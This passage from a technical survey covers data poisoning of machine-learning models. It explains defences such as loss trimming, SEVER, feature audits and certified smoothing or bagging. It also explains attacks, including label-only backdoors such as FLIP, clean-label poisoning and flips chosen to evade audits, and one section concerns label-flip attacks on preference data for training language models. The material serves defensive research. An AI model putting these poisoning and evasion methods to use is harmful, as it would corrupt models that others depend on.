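Neither kind of error comes from an attacker who picks individual images for the damage they would do. Shen and Sanghavi also tested trimming against deliberate poison, using a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. They took images from another class, added a small X or L as the trigger, and labelled them as the target class. The number of poisoned images was 5% of the size of the target class. After ordinary training, networks assigned 96–98% of test images with the trigger to the target class. Trimming with α = 98% reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3% in the four cases they report, with hardly any change in accuracy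 on ordinary images. The defence worked poorly without early stopping, which suggests that it depends on a phase of training when the network has not yet learned the trigger. The attack was not designed to make the network learn the trigger sooner.

### SEVER: filtering by gradients

A low loss shows that a model fits an example, which is also what happens when the example has pulled the model towards itself. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look at the pull instead. An example's gradient gives the direction and strength with which it would change the model's parameters. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples nearly cancel. To move the model far, a small group of poisoned examples has to pull hard, and mostly in one direction. SEVER looks for such a group:

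1. Train the model, and calculate each example's gradient at the trained parameters.
2. Subtract the average gradient, and find the direction in which the remainders vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its component in that direction.
4. Remove examples with the highest scores, and retrain.

Suppose 1,000 examples have gradients with 100 components, and each component varies by about 1 among honest examples. A typical honest gradient then has a length of about 10. If 20 poisoned examples also have gradients of length 10, a filter based on length, like the sphere filter, cannot tell them apart. But if all 20 point the same way, they nearly triple the variance in that direction, which is how SEVER's second step finds it. The poisoned examples then score about 100 in that direction, while honest examples score about 1.

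The guarantee holds against an adversary who is "nasty" in Bshouty and colleagues' sense and replaces a share ε of the examples. It assumes that, at every possible setting of the parameters, the honest gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and their average is close to the true average gradient over the whole distribution. With probability at least 90%, SEVER then finds parameters at which the true average gradient is no larger than a constant times σ√ε, apart from the training algorithm's own inaccuracy, so no small change to the model would quickly reduce its average loss on clean data.

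The bound does not grow with the number of parameters, whereas Diakonikolas and colleagues note that simpler ways of removing outliers tolerate less poison as that number rises. If the loss is convex, as the hinge loss of an SVM is, the average loss is also close to the lowest possible. A neural network can have a small gradient and still be a poor model. The guarantee is distributional, and it is loose at small budgets because it scales with the square root of the poisoned fraction, which turns 1% into 10%. The theorem for the hinge loss has a fourth root, which turns 1% into 32% before any constants.

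The main test on real classification data used the Enron spam emails and the attack algorithm of Koh and colleagues, run with 96 settings. An SVM trained on clean data had an error of 3%. With 1% poison, SEVER's error under the attack most damaging to it was 7.3%, while the other filters' errors under the attacks most damaging to them ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error was 13.5%.

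That last figure came from six of the 48 attacks at this budget, and on the other 42 the error never exceeded 7%. In the six successful attacks, the model classified some of the poison correctly by a wide margin, so these examples had zero hinge loss and no gradient. After SEVER removed the other poison and retrained, the new model fit these examples badly, and they received high scores. Diakonikolas and colleagues had used two rounds of removal. A third round reduced the error on all six attacks to 7.4% or less, but they chose to add it after seeing the failure.

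The experiments used a simpler version of SEVER than the one the theorem covers. It removes a fixed share of the examples in a fixed number of rounds, while the version in the proof removes a random number and stops when the variance is low enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the fixed share from the true amount of poison. Because all the poison might be in the smaller class, they removed at least twice as many examples as the attacker added, which must have included some legitimate emails. They also tuned the SVM's regularisation on the clean data, which a real defender does not have.

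### Guessing how much to discard

TRIM and the experimental version of SEVER need the amount of poison as an input, and iterative trimming needs a share α below the clean share. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* reports that, with 4% poison in the three datasets that Jagielski and colleagues had used, TRIM gave the lowest test error when its input was set to 4%. A lower input left poison in the training set, and a higher one removed clean examples that the model needed.

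Shen and Sanghavi used 5% of the usual MNIST images to measure the effect of discarding too many training examples. The table shows test accuracy for several values of α.

| Errors | Correct labels | No trimming | α 5 points below clean share | 10 below | 15 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| Systematic | 90% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Random | 30% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
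| Random | 90% | 92.5% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 90.3% |

The paper concludes that the method is not very sensitive to α. That is fair when many labels are systematically wrong, since all three settings then do far better than no trimming. When 90% of the labels are correct, trimming barely helps even at the best setting, and each poorly chosen α lowers accuracy by one or two points. No training set in the experiments was entirely clean, so these results are the closest available measure of how much accuracy trimming loses on clean data. The experiments also don't test an α above the share of correct labels, which would force the method to keep some wrong ones.

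Developers usually choose settings like α by checking accuracy on held-out data, as Shen and Sanghavi recommend, but data held out from a poisoned set is poisoned too. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* proposes iTrim, which runs TRIM with several guesses of the poisoned share and tracks the training loss. Discarding a little more data lowers the loss sharply while extreme poison remains, so iTrim stops where the loss levels off. On 26 datasets it beat TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%, by the widest margin when the true share was much lower. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, the median error rose by 29% without a defence and returned to its clean level with iTrim.

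The attack in those tests moved the target value to the opposite end of its range, which produces an obvious bend in the error curve. In the example with the bad 10, the lowest average squared error falls from 9.2 with five values kept to 0.25 with four and 0.22 with three, so four is clearly the right number to keep. With the bad 4.5, the averages are 1.64, 0.92 and 0.39, with no bend at four for iTrim to detect.

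### Rare honest examples and well-fitted poison

Discarding badly fitted examples is harmless, or even useful, when they are recording errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues added a little poison to a drug-discovery dataset and found that every filter they tried gave a lower error than training on the original data, apparently because the original data already contained some outliers.

A clean example can also have a high loss because few others resemble it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training emails are in Welsh, and a defender who fears poisoning discards the 5% with the highest loss. The first model fits the Welsh emails badly because there are so few of them, so all 300 may be among the 500 discarded. The next model is trained without any Welsh and fits those emails even worse, so they stay excluded. If 3% of future email is in Welsh, overall accuracy drops by at most three percentage points,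 even if the filter becomes useless to Welsh speakers. SEVER is no safer for Welsh speakers, because a small group of emails with distinctive vocabulary can pull the model in a common direction, as poison does.

Poison that the model fits well has low loss, so selecting by loss keeps it, as in Koh and colleagues' attack on the loss filter. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a filter that repeatedly removes high-loss examples and retrains. It is similar to iterative trimming, except that discarded examples cannot return. On artificial data with 500 features, 1.5% well-chosen poison raised the filter's error from 5.8% on clean data to above 30%. SEVER's error stayed close to 5.8% under the same attack, and its worst result at any poison budget up to 3% was 9.05%. For SVMs at least, loss alone is a weak basis for selecting examples when an attacker can choose the poison's features.

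### Trimming against chosen flips in 2026

An attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom but can still influence a ranking by loss, because flipping an example's label changes that example's loss directly and the losses of other examples through training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead rank examples by a quantity that a flip cannot change. They study a method for training language models on pairs of responses, where the label records which response people preferred. For the simplified models they analyse, this method amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

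Flipping such a label changes the example's gradient by the same vector whatever the current parameters. The vector's length depends only on the distance between the two responses' features. A defender can therefore calculate, before training and without knowing which labels are false, how much damage each flip could do. If the attacker can flip up to *K* labels, the defender removes the *K* examples with the largest potential effect or, in a softer version, gives them less weight.

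Yang and colleagues bound how much any choice of *K* flips can change the average gradient. One part of the bound covers the clean information lost, and the other covers the flips that remain. The bound does not establish that trimming helps. Without any defence, *K* flips among *N* examples can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the *K* largest effects divided by *N*, and the version of the bound that a defender can calculate adds further terms to this quantity. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not rank defences.

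In their experiments on three datasets of human preferences, removal helped most when the flips fell on the examples with the largest potential effect. An attacker who knows the rule can flip other examples, but each of those flips has less effect. A defender who allows for *K* flips discards *K* examples even if nobody has attacked. The ranking doesn't use the loss, so these results are only indirect evidence about TRIM and iterative trimming.

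Attacks that change only labels have become far more precise than the errors Shen and Sanghavi simulated. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes one called FLIP, which installs a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier by changing 3% of the labels and none of the images. The trigger then works on 99.7% of test images, and clean accuracy falls by about three percentage points. Trimming the 5% of training examples with the highest loss could remove every false label, but only if they all fell within that 5%. Trimming's success against random and systematic errors is little evidence that they would. However, SPECTRE, one of three defences that FLIP's designers tried, cut the trigger's success rate to 1.7% while keeping 91.5% accuracy.

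## Deep networks trained on flipped labels (2017–2026)

Trimming by loss relies on networks fitting correct labels before false ones. Early experiments gave seemingly contradictory results on how much false labels harm a network. In some, networks memorized random labels and then did no better than guessing on new images, while in others they classified well even though about nine in ten of their training labels were wrong.

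### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A small version of the image-recognition network Inception fitted all 50,000 labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it reached 85.8%. A full-size Inception fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Random labels took only moderately longer to fit than true ones, and common forms of regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation.

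The researchers also replaced only some of the labels, each with probability *p*. The networks again fitted every training label, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as *p* approached 1. The networks had learned whatever pattern remained in the labels and memorised the exceptions.

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on random labels still learned useful features if training included data augmentation, meaning randomly altered copies of each image. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that memorise the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones.

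### Counting labels in ten classes

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept the clean training examples and added randomly labelled ones. A convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels for every clean one, and a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every clean one.

If one of 101 images of the digit 3 has a clean label and the other 100 have labels spread evenly across the ten classes, 11 images are labeled 3 and 10 are labeled as each of the other digits, so the correct label is still the most common.

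| Labels on 101 images of a 3 | "3" | "8" | Each other digit | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean, 100 random | 11 | 10 | 10 | "3" |
| The same, with one "3" changed to "8" | 10 | 11 | 10 | "8" |
| All clean, with 51 changed to "8" | 50 | 51 | 0 | "8" |

The first and last rows correspond to the random and systematic errors in Shen and Sanghavi's experiments. In the first row, the correct label is still the most common even though 90 of the 101 labels are wrong. In the last row, only 51 wrong labels are enough to outnumber it. When labels are completely random, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, no label is more common than the others, so there is nothing to learn.

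These counts are averages, and a lead of one in 101 labels could easily disappear by chance. If a digit has *n* clean labels and α*n* random ones, the correct label leads by *n*, while the count for each class varies by about 0.3√(α*n*). To keep the lead equally safe, *n* must therefore grow in proportion to α. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. When noise replaces clean labels instead of adding to them, both the lead and the number of clean labels shrink. At *p* = 0.99, only about 500 of CIFAR-10's labels are not replaced.

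Networks learn from small batches of examples. Within a batch, the updates from random labels roughly cancel, so the combined update moves the network slightly towards the correct answer. Larger batches made the networks more resistant to label noise.

Rolnick and colleagues also biased the noise towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They stress that this noise was not chosen to do harm.

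An attacker can instead concentrate a few label flips on one kind of input, as in Angluin and Laird's example. A network flexible enough to memorise exceptions can also learn a separate label for a small group of similar images.

### Indiscriminate attacks on networks

Early attempts to lower a network's overall accuracy did little harm. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that one such attack reduced accuracy by under 1%. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) attributed this partly to the attack methods. Many assume a convex loss, and many adjust one poisoned example at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones in bulk. They trained it to raise the victim network's loss on held-out images,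 accounting for how the poison would change the victim's parameters. The labels stayed the same, so this is a clean-label attack.

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the same three researchers damaged a trained network's parameters directly, then searched for poisoned images that would make training produce the damaged network. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The poison budget is again relative to the clean data, so at 100% half of the training set is poison.

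| Data and model | Clean accuracy | False labels only, 3% | 2022 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 |

On MNIST, logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost more accuracy than either network in every column. Memorisation is a plausible reason, since a network can often fit a false label without changing its other predictions, as can an SVM with an RBF kernel. But the large differences between the 2022 and 2023 columns indicate that the early losses were small partly because the attacks were weak.

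The 2023 figures also overstate the danger because the attacker could use pixel values that no real image contains. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the range found in the clean data, the accuracy losses at 3% poisoning fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression and to 3.3 and 5.9 points for the two MNIST networks. Both attacks also require the attacker to know the model and its clean training data.

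Removing the 3% of examples with the highest loss hardly weakened the 2022 attack, changing the convolutional network's drop from 1.11 points to 1.10. SEVER, which filters by gradients, reduced the drop to 0.98 points. Against the 2023 attack without the pixel limit, SEVER reduced the same network's drop from 9.6 points to 5.6.

In 2022, Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, and the two MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy. This result is hard to explain. Their stated rule relabels a digit *y* as 10 − *y*, so every added 3 is labelled "7". If they used that rule here, the labels "3" and "7" would have been about equally common among images of 3s, the point at which accuracy dropped in Rolnick and colleagues' tests. The result therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it as evidence that networks withstand concentrated flips.

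### What the poisoning threshold limits

Lu and colleagues also calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make training stop at a particular bad model. Training can stop only where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. At a bad model, the gradients of the clean examples usually don't sum to zero by themselves, so the gradients of the poisoned examples must offset them.

For logistic regression with two classes, an example with margin *t* has the loss log(1 + e^(−*t*)). Multiplying its gradient by the model's weights and summing gives −*t*/(1 + e^*t*), which never falls below about −0.28, whatever the example's features. Let *G* be the average of this quantity over the clean data. If *G* is positive, the poison can cancel it only when the budget ε satisfies

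$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{G}{0.28}.$$

If a bad model misclassifies every clean example with a margin of −1, then *G* is 0.73 and τ is 2.6, so the attacker needs 2.6 poisoned examples for every clean one. Dividing the model's weights by ten changes none of its predictions, but the margins become −0.1 and τ drops to 0.19. Smaller weights lower τ further, towards zero. The threshold therefore limits which exact parameters an attacker can reach, but not how much accuracy the attacker can destroy. Squared-error regression has no threshold, which is consistent with least squares' breakdown point of zero.

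For networks, exceeding the threshold τ is necessary to reach the chosen parameters but may not be enough. Lu and colleagues list thresholds of 98% for the MNIST convolutional network and 129% for ResNet-18, using the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The formula they prove for ten classes gives thresholds about a quarter as large. At a budget of 3%, far below the threshold from either formula, ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points, compared with 21.7 points for the attacker's target model. An attack can therefore miss its target model and still do most of the harm, so a poison budget below τ is not necessarily safe.

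### Clean-label attacks on a single image

A targeted attacker has to change only one prediction. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi and colleagues (2018) made small changes to a correctly labelled image so that the network's internal features for it nearly matched those of the target image. Training on the altered image with its correct label tends to make the network assign the target to the same class.

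*Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2021) matched gradients instead of features. The attacker starts with a network trained on clean data and calculates which parameter change would make it assign the target the desired class. The attacker then alters the poisoned images slightly so that ordinary training on them changes the parameters in nearly the same direction. This avoids backpropagating through a whole training run. But the calculation holds the network fixed and matches only the direction of the change, so, as Lu and colleagues point out, retraining is not guaranteed to produce the model the attacker wants.

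Success rates for such attacks are hard to compare across papers. In a 2021 benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks under common conditions and found that success depended strongly on the test setting. Lu and colleagues found the same for indiscriminate attacks. An attack that had worked against networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points in networks trained on 42,000. With the share of poison held at 3%, larger training sets were harder to poison.

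### Backdoors made from labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor in a model by changing only its training labels. Until then, models trained on clean images had seemed safe from backdoors. Crowdworkers could carry out such an attack, as could anyone who supplies a teacher model whose outputs serve as labels for another model. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%) made the backdoor's trigger work 99.4% of the time, while clean accuracy dropped by 1.8%.

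FLIP first simulates an ordinary backdoor attack with altered images and records how the network's parameters change during training. It then searches for labels that would produce similar changes when the images are clean. The attacker flips the labels for which a wrong class scores highest relative to the correct one in this search. The victim's network ends up with parameters close to those of a backdoored network, although no training image contains the trigger.

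In one example, 1,500 labels were flipped to make the network classify trucks with the trigger as deer, and 1,297 of those flips were on truck images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training trucks, so about 74% of them kept their correct label. This helps explain why the network still classified ordinary images well, and why checking clean accuracy would give the defender little warning.

### Where to look for the flipped labels

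In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam (October 2026) studied how a defender could find such flips without verified labels. They attacked ResNet-32, a small image network, with 1,500 flips on CIFAR-10. They chose four pairs of classes, and in each pair the trigger was meant to make the network classify images from the source class as the target class.

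Defences against backdoors often search the features of the network trained on the poisoned labels. Dey and Islam changed only the source of the features, keeping the detection tests and labels the same. They compared features from the poisoned network with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. As a control, they also used features from a ResNet-32 trained on clean labels, which a real defender would not have.

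One test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. Another averages the features of each class, leaves out the 20% of images furthest from that average, and averages the rest. It then measures how much better an image matches another class's average than its own class's.

The detection score is the probability that a flipped image is rated more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 50%. When the attack relabelled dogs as cats, the neighbour test scored 54.6% on the poisoned network's features, 96.7% on DINOv2's and 99.5% on those of a network trained on clean labels. That last network had the same architecture as the poisoned one, so the architecture cannot explain the low score. Fitting the false labels had moved the flipped images' features in among those of their false class.

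Some tests, however, work worse on separate features. Activation clustering ignores individual labels and looks for a distinct cluster inside each labelled class. Among the images labelled cat, it scored 90.3% on the poisoned network's features but only 12.2% on DINOv2's. DINOv2 has not learned the trigger, so its features do not contain that cluster.

Ranking images by the poisoned network's own loss was better than guessing, but catching 90% of the flips would mean deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack. For the same catch rate, the class-average test on DINOv2's features would delete 69 and 2,082. The losses came from a fully trained network, so trimming that starts early in training, as Shen and Sanghavi recommend, might work better.

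### Checking the retrained network

Dey and Islam then removed the suspicious images, retrained ResNet-32 and measured how often the trigger still worked. They compared the class-average audit with SPECTRE, which looks within each class for unusual patterns in the poisoned network's features. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
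|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on clean labels reached 92.6% accuracy. In the truck-to-deer attack, at least 1,481 of the 2,981 deleted images must have had correct labels, because there were only 1,500 flips. Losing them lowered accuracy only slightly, which is indirect evidence that the audit would also do little harm to an unattacked training set. Including retraining, the audit took about as long as 1.08 training runs, while SPECTRE took as long as two because it needs a poisoned network to inspect.

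SPECTRE seems less wasteful if the defender knows which class the attacker is targeting. In the dog-to-cat attack, it could then find 82.8% of the flips while deleting 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is roughly comparable with the audit.

Retraining also showed that a method with a better detection score can be a worse defence. For the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 95.9% on DINOv2's features and the class-average test scored 95.1%. Yet when each method removed the same number of images, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average test. The detection score depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only about the top 5%.

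### Where the audit fell short

The audit eliminated the backdoor for only one of the four pairs. For the other three, the trigger still worked about 24% of the time. Some of these cases are ordinary classification errors, since even a network trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats.

Dey and Islam tried to predict such failures before any attack. For each pair, they counted the source images with at least half of their nearest neighbours in the target class, because a flipped label on such an image looks normal. The count was 0 for truck to deer, 72 for car to truck, 82 for cat to dog and 265 for dog to cat. The audit worked only on truck to deer, which is consistent with its count of zero. But 29 of the 90 possible pairs have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of them. Among the other three pairs, a higher count did not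 mean that more of the attack survived.

An attacker who knows the audit can avoid it. When the attacker chose dog-to-cat flips to get past the class-average test, it found only 1.4% of them. The cruder neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to evade, since under an equally strict limit on suspicion an attacker could place only five flips against it, compared with 579 against the class-average test.

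Switching to the test that the attacker had not prepared for did not clearly produce a safer network. When the flips were chosen to evade the class-average test, removing 5% of the images caught 28.4% of the flips with that test and 45.0% with the neighbour test. After retraining, the trigger worked 24.2% of the time with the class-average test and 22.2% with the neighbour test, a difference too small to be conclusive after three runs. Evading the audit weakened the attack, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no defence. That result may understate what an attacker could do, because this one chose which labels to flip but did not redesign the rest of the attack around the audit.

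All the evidence comes from one dataset (CIFAR-10), one victim architecture and one working trigger, and CIFAR-10 suits DINOv2 unusually well. Assigning each image the class of its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features gives 96.3% accuracy, more than ResNet-32 achieves when trained on clean labels. Medical scans and satellite images may look unlike DINOv2's training data, in which case an image's nearest neighbours may not share its true class and so may not reveal a false label.

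## Certificates from randomised labels and random subsets (2020–2026)

An attacker who knows how an audit works can choose flips that it misses. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues left the false labels in the training set instead of trying to find them, and proved how many flips each prediction could withstand, whichever labels the attacker chose. They describe this as the first pointwise certificate against any kind of data poisoning.

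Their method adapts randomised smoothing, a defence against evasion. That defence makes many noisy copies of a test input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed that the argument works for any procedure with a yes-or-no output, including one that trains a classifier and then applies it. They therefore add the noise to the training labels:

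1. Flip each training label independently with probability *q*, which is below one half.
2. Train a classifier on the noisy labels and use it to classify the test input.
3. Repeat with fresh flips, and return the class that most of the classifiers choose.

### How far the attacker can shift the vote

Let *p* be the probability that a classifier trained this way chooses the winning class, and suppose the attacker changes *r* labels. A label that the attacker leaves alone has the same distribution after the random flips as before. For a label that the attacker changes, the probabilities *q* and 1 − *q* swap places. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily samples reveal which of two distributions they came from. For one changed label it is

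$$(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q} + q\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The random flips are independent, so the divergences add up, and *r* changed labels give *r* times this amount. Each classifier's vote depends on the attacked data only through the noisy labels, so the distribution of votes cannot diverge by more than the distribution of labels does. To overturn the result, the attacker must reduce the winner's share from *p* to one half, which requires a divergence of at least −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). With two classes, the prediction therefore stays the same whenever

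$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

With *p* = 0.99, the formula certifies 19 flips at *q* = 0.4 and 80 at *q* = 0.45. More noise makes the attacker's flips harder to tell from random ones, so the divergence per flip drops from 0.081 to 0.020.

But more noise also reduces *p*, because the classifiers train on more wrong labels. Suppose the base classifier gives a test input the most common label among its 101 nearest training examples, and all 101 start with the correct label. At *q* = 0.4, about 61 labels stay correct on average, and the majority is right in 98% of noisy training sets. At *q* = 0.45, only about 56 stay correct, and the majority is right in 84%. The formula certifies 15 flips at both noise levels.

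An attacker would need 51 flips to change that prediction. The certificate is lower partly because it uses only *p*, so it must also hold for more fragile learners with the same *p*, and partly because the formula is loose. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a tight version, based on counting combinations of flips, that certifies about twice as many flips for the same *p* but can take much longer to compute.

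### Linear models that need no ensemble

Estimating *p* by sampling would take thousands of training runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by fitting a linear model with least squares. If the labels are 0 and 1, the model's output for a test input is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i y_i,$$

and it predicts class 1 when the sum is at least ½. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the features of the training examples and the test input but not on the labels. A new set of noisy labels therefore requires a new sum, not a new training run.

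Sampling is also unnecessary. The sum's random terms are independent, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of ½. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, whereas certificates based on sampled votes hold only with high probability (Rosenfeld, 2020, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*).

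The features must come from a source that label flips cannot affect. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used SimCLR, which learns image features without labels. To separate the digits 1 and 7, they trained a network on the other eight digits. For Dogfish, they trained one on ImageNet after removing every picture of a dog or a fish.

Their formula for the regularisation strength includes the model's errors on the training labels, so label flips change the strength and therefore the weights $\alpha_i$. The certificate, however, treats those weights as fixed. To make the guarantee strict, a defender would have to set the strength without using the labels.

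### Results on digits, photographs and reviews

The table gives certified accuracy at particular attack budgets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Flips | Share of labels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | About 520 | 4% | 75% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 23 | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 175 | 0.35% | 50% |

On CIFAR-10 with *q* = 0.12, certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the level of random guessing, for up to 427 label flips. The median certified robustness was 175 flips. Levine and Feizi certified nine changes on the same dataset, but their attacker could insert and delete whole images.

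Clean accuracy on MNIST-1-7 was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. On IMDB it was 79.1% at *q* = 0.01 and 79.0% at *q* = 0.1, so a tenfold increase in noise made almost no difference. Steinhardt and colleagues' undefended classifier reached about 88% on the same reviews. Most of the loss on IMDB probably comes from the features, since Rosenfeld and colleagues represented each review by the average of all its word vectors, including those of irrelevant words.

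On Dogfish, the noise contributed nothing to the model's robustness. With *q* = 0.0001, the noise flips an average of 0.18 of the 1,800 labels, so 84% of the noisy training sets contain no flips. The majority vote must then match the prediction of an ordinary least-squares model trained once without the noise. The undefended network could misclassify more than 99% of the test images after at most 23 flips, but it used different features and a different loss, which must explain the gap between the two models.

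For two classes, a defender can calculate the exact radius of such a least-squares model without adding noise, again with fixed regularisation. Each flip changes the sum by a known amount, whatever the other flips are, so the worst attack makes the most harmful flips first. If the sum is 0.9 and the four most harmful flips lower it by 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, three flips leave it at 0.53 and a fourth brings it to 0.45, so the prediction withstands exactly three flips. As *q* approaches zero, the smoothing formula certifies only about half the number of flips needed to change the prediction. Smoothing is more useful for learners whose response to flips is too complicated to calculate this way.

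Sampling also could not have produced the Dogfish certificate. Certifying 23 flips at *q* = 0.0001 requires 1 − *p* to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. The Chernoff bound can establish a probability that small, though Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic to calculate it.

They also claim that their defence covers clean-label attacks, arguing that altering an image so that it no longer matches its label is equivalent to altering the label. The certificate does not support this claim, because it assumes that the features, and therefore the weights $\alpha_i$, stay fixed. An attacker who can change features may do more damage with one example than with several label flips, as the nearest-mean classifier illustrated.

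### Random subsets that miss the poison

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each base classifier on a small random subset of the training data and takes a vote among the classifiers. Jia and colleagues showed that this old technique already provides a certificate against poisoning. A classifier whose subset contains no poisoned example is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the attack can change only the votes of the other classifiers.

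Rose and Oprea derive the certificate for an attacker who replaces *m* of *n* training examples. If each subset consists of *k* random draws with replacement, the chance that it contains at least one poisoned example is

$$\delta = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

In the worst case, all of these subsets switch from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner loses δ and the runner-up gains δ, so the prediction cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2δ. The proof holds for any learner and any type of poison, including flipped labels and rewritten images.

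The next table applies this rule to the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The last column gives the largest number of replacements for which a unanimous vote can be certified.

| Draws per subset | Chance of poison with 100 replacements | Lead required | Maximum radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.9% | 9.8 points | 1,370 |
| 100 | 15.4% | 30.7 points | 414 |
| 1,000 | 81.1% | Impossible | 41 |

Smaller subsets are more likely to contain no poisoned examples, but they give each classifier less training data. A subset of 30 MNIST images contains only about three of each digit. That is enough for many predictions, and Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of test images at 100 changes. Harder tasks need larger subsets. Rose and Oprea used 1,000 draws per subset in some CIFAR-10 experiments. With 50,000 training images, the formula then caps the radius of pure bagging at 34.

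The defender also has to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of classifiers. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and chose their confidence intervals so that, with probability at least 99.9%, all the certificates on a test set hold. Under this requirement, even 1,000 unanimous votes show only that the winner's true share is about 98% or more.

Because each subset has only 100 images, one pass through all 10,000 subsets processes only about 17 times as many images as one pass through MNIST. Training the 10,000 networks still takes much more computation than training Rosenfeld and colleagues' single linear model.

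### Adding noise inside the subsets

The bagging certificate counts a classifier as compromised if its training subset contains even one poisoned example. This is too pessimistic when the attacker can make only small changes, because random noise may mask them. BagFlip, a method from 2022, therefore draws a subset and randomly changes some of its features and labels. It can also add noise to the test input, which extends the certificate to backdoor attacks.

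BagFlip works with features that take a limited number of values. It assumes a limit on how many features the attacker changes, but not on the size of each change. It treats the label as another feature, with the same possible values and flip probability. Rose and Oprea point out that it therefore cannot certify robustness to label attacks on a ten-class dataset whose features are all 0 or 1.

Another earlier defence, RAB, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without drawing subsets. Its certificate holds only if the total distance that the attacker moves the data stays within a limit. If *m* examples each move a distance ε, the total is ε√*m*, so the noise must grow with √*m*. When many examples are poisoned, the data becomes too noisy for a classifier to learn from.

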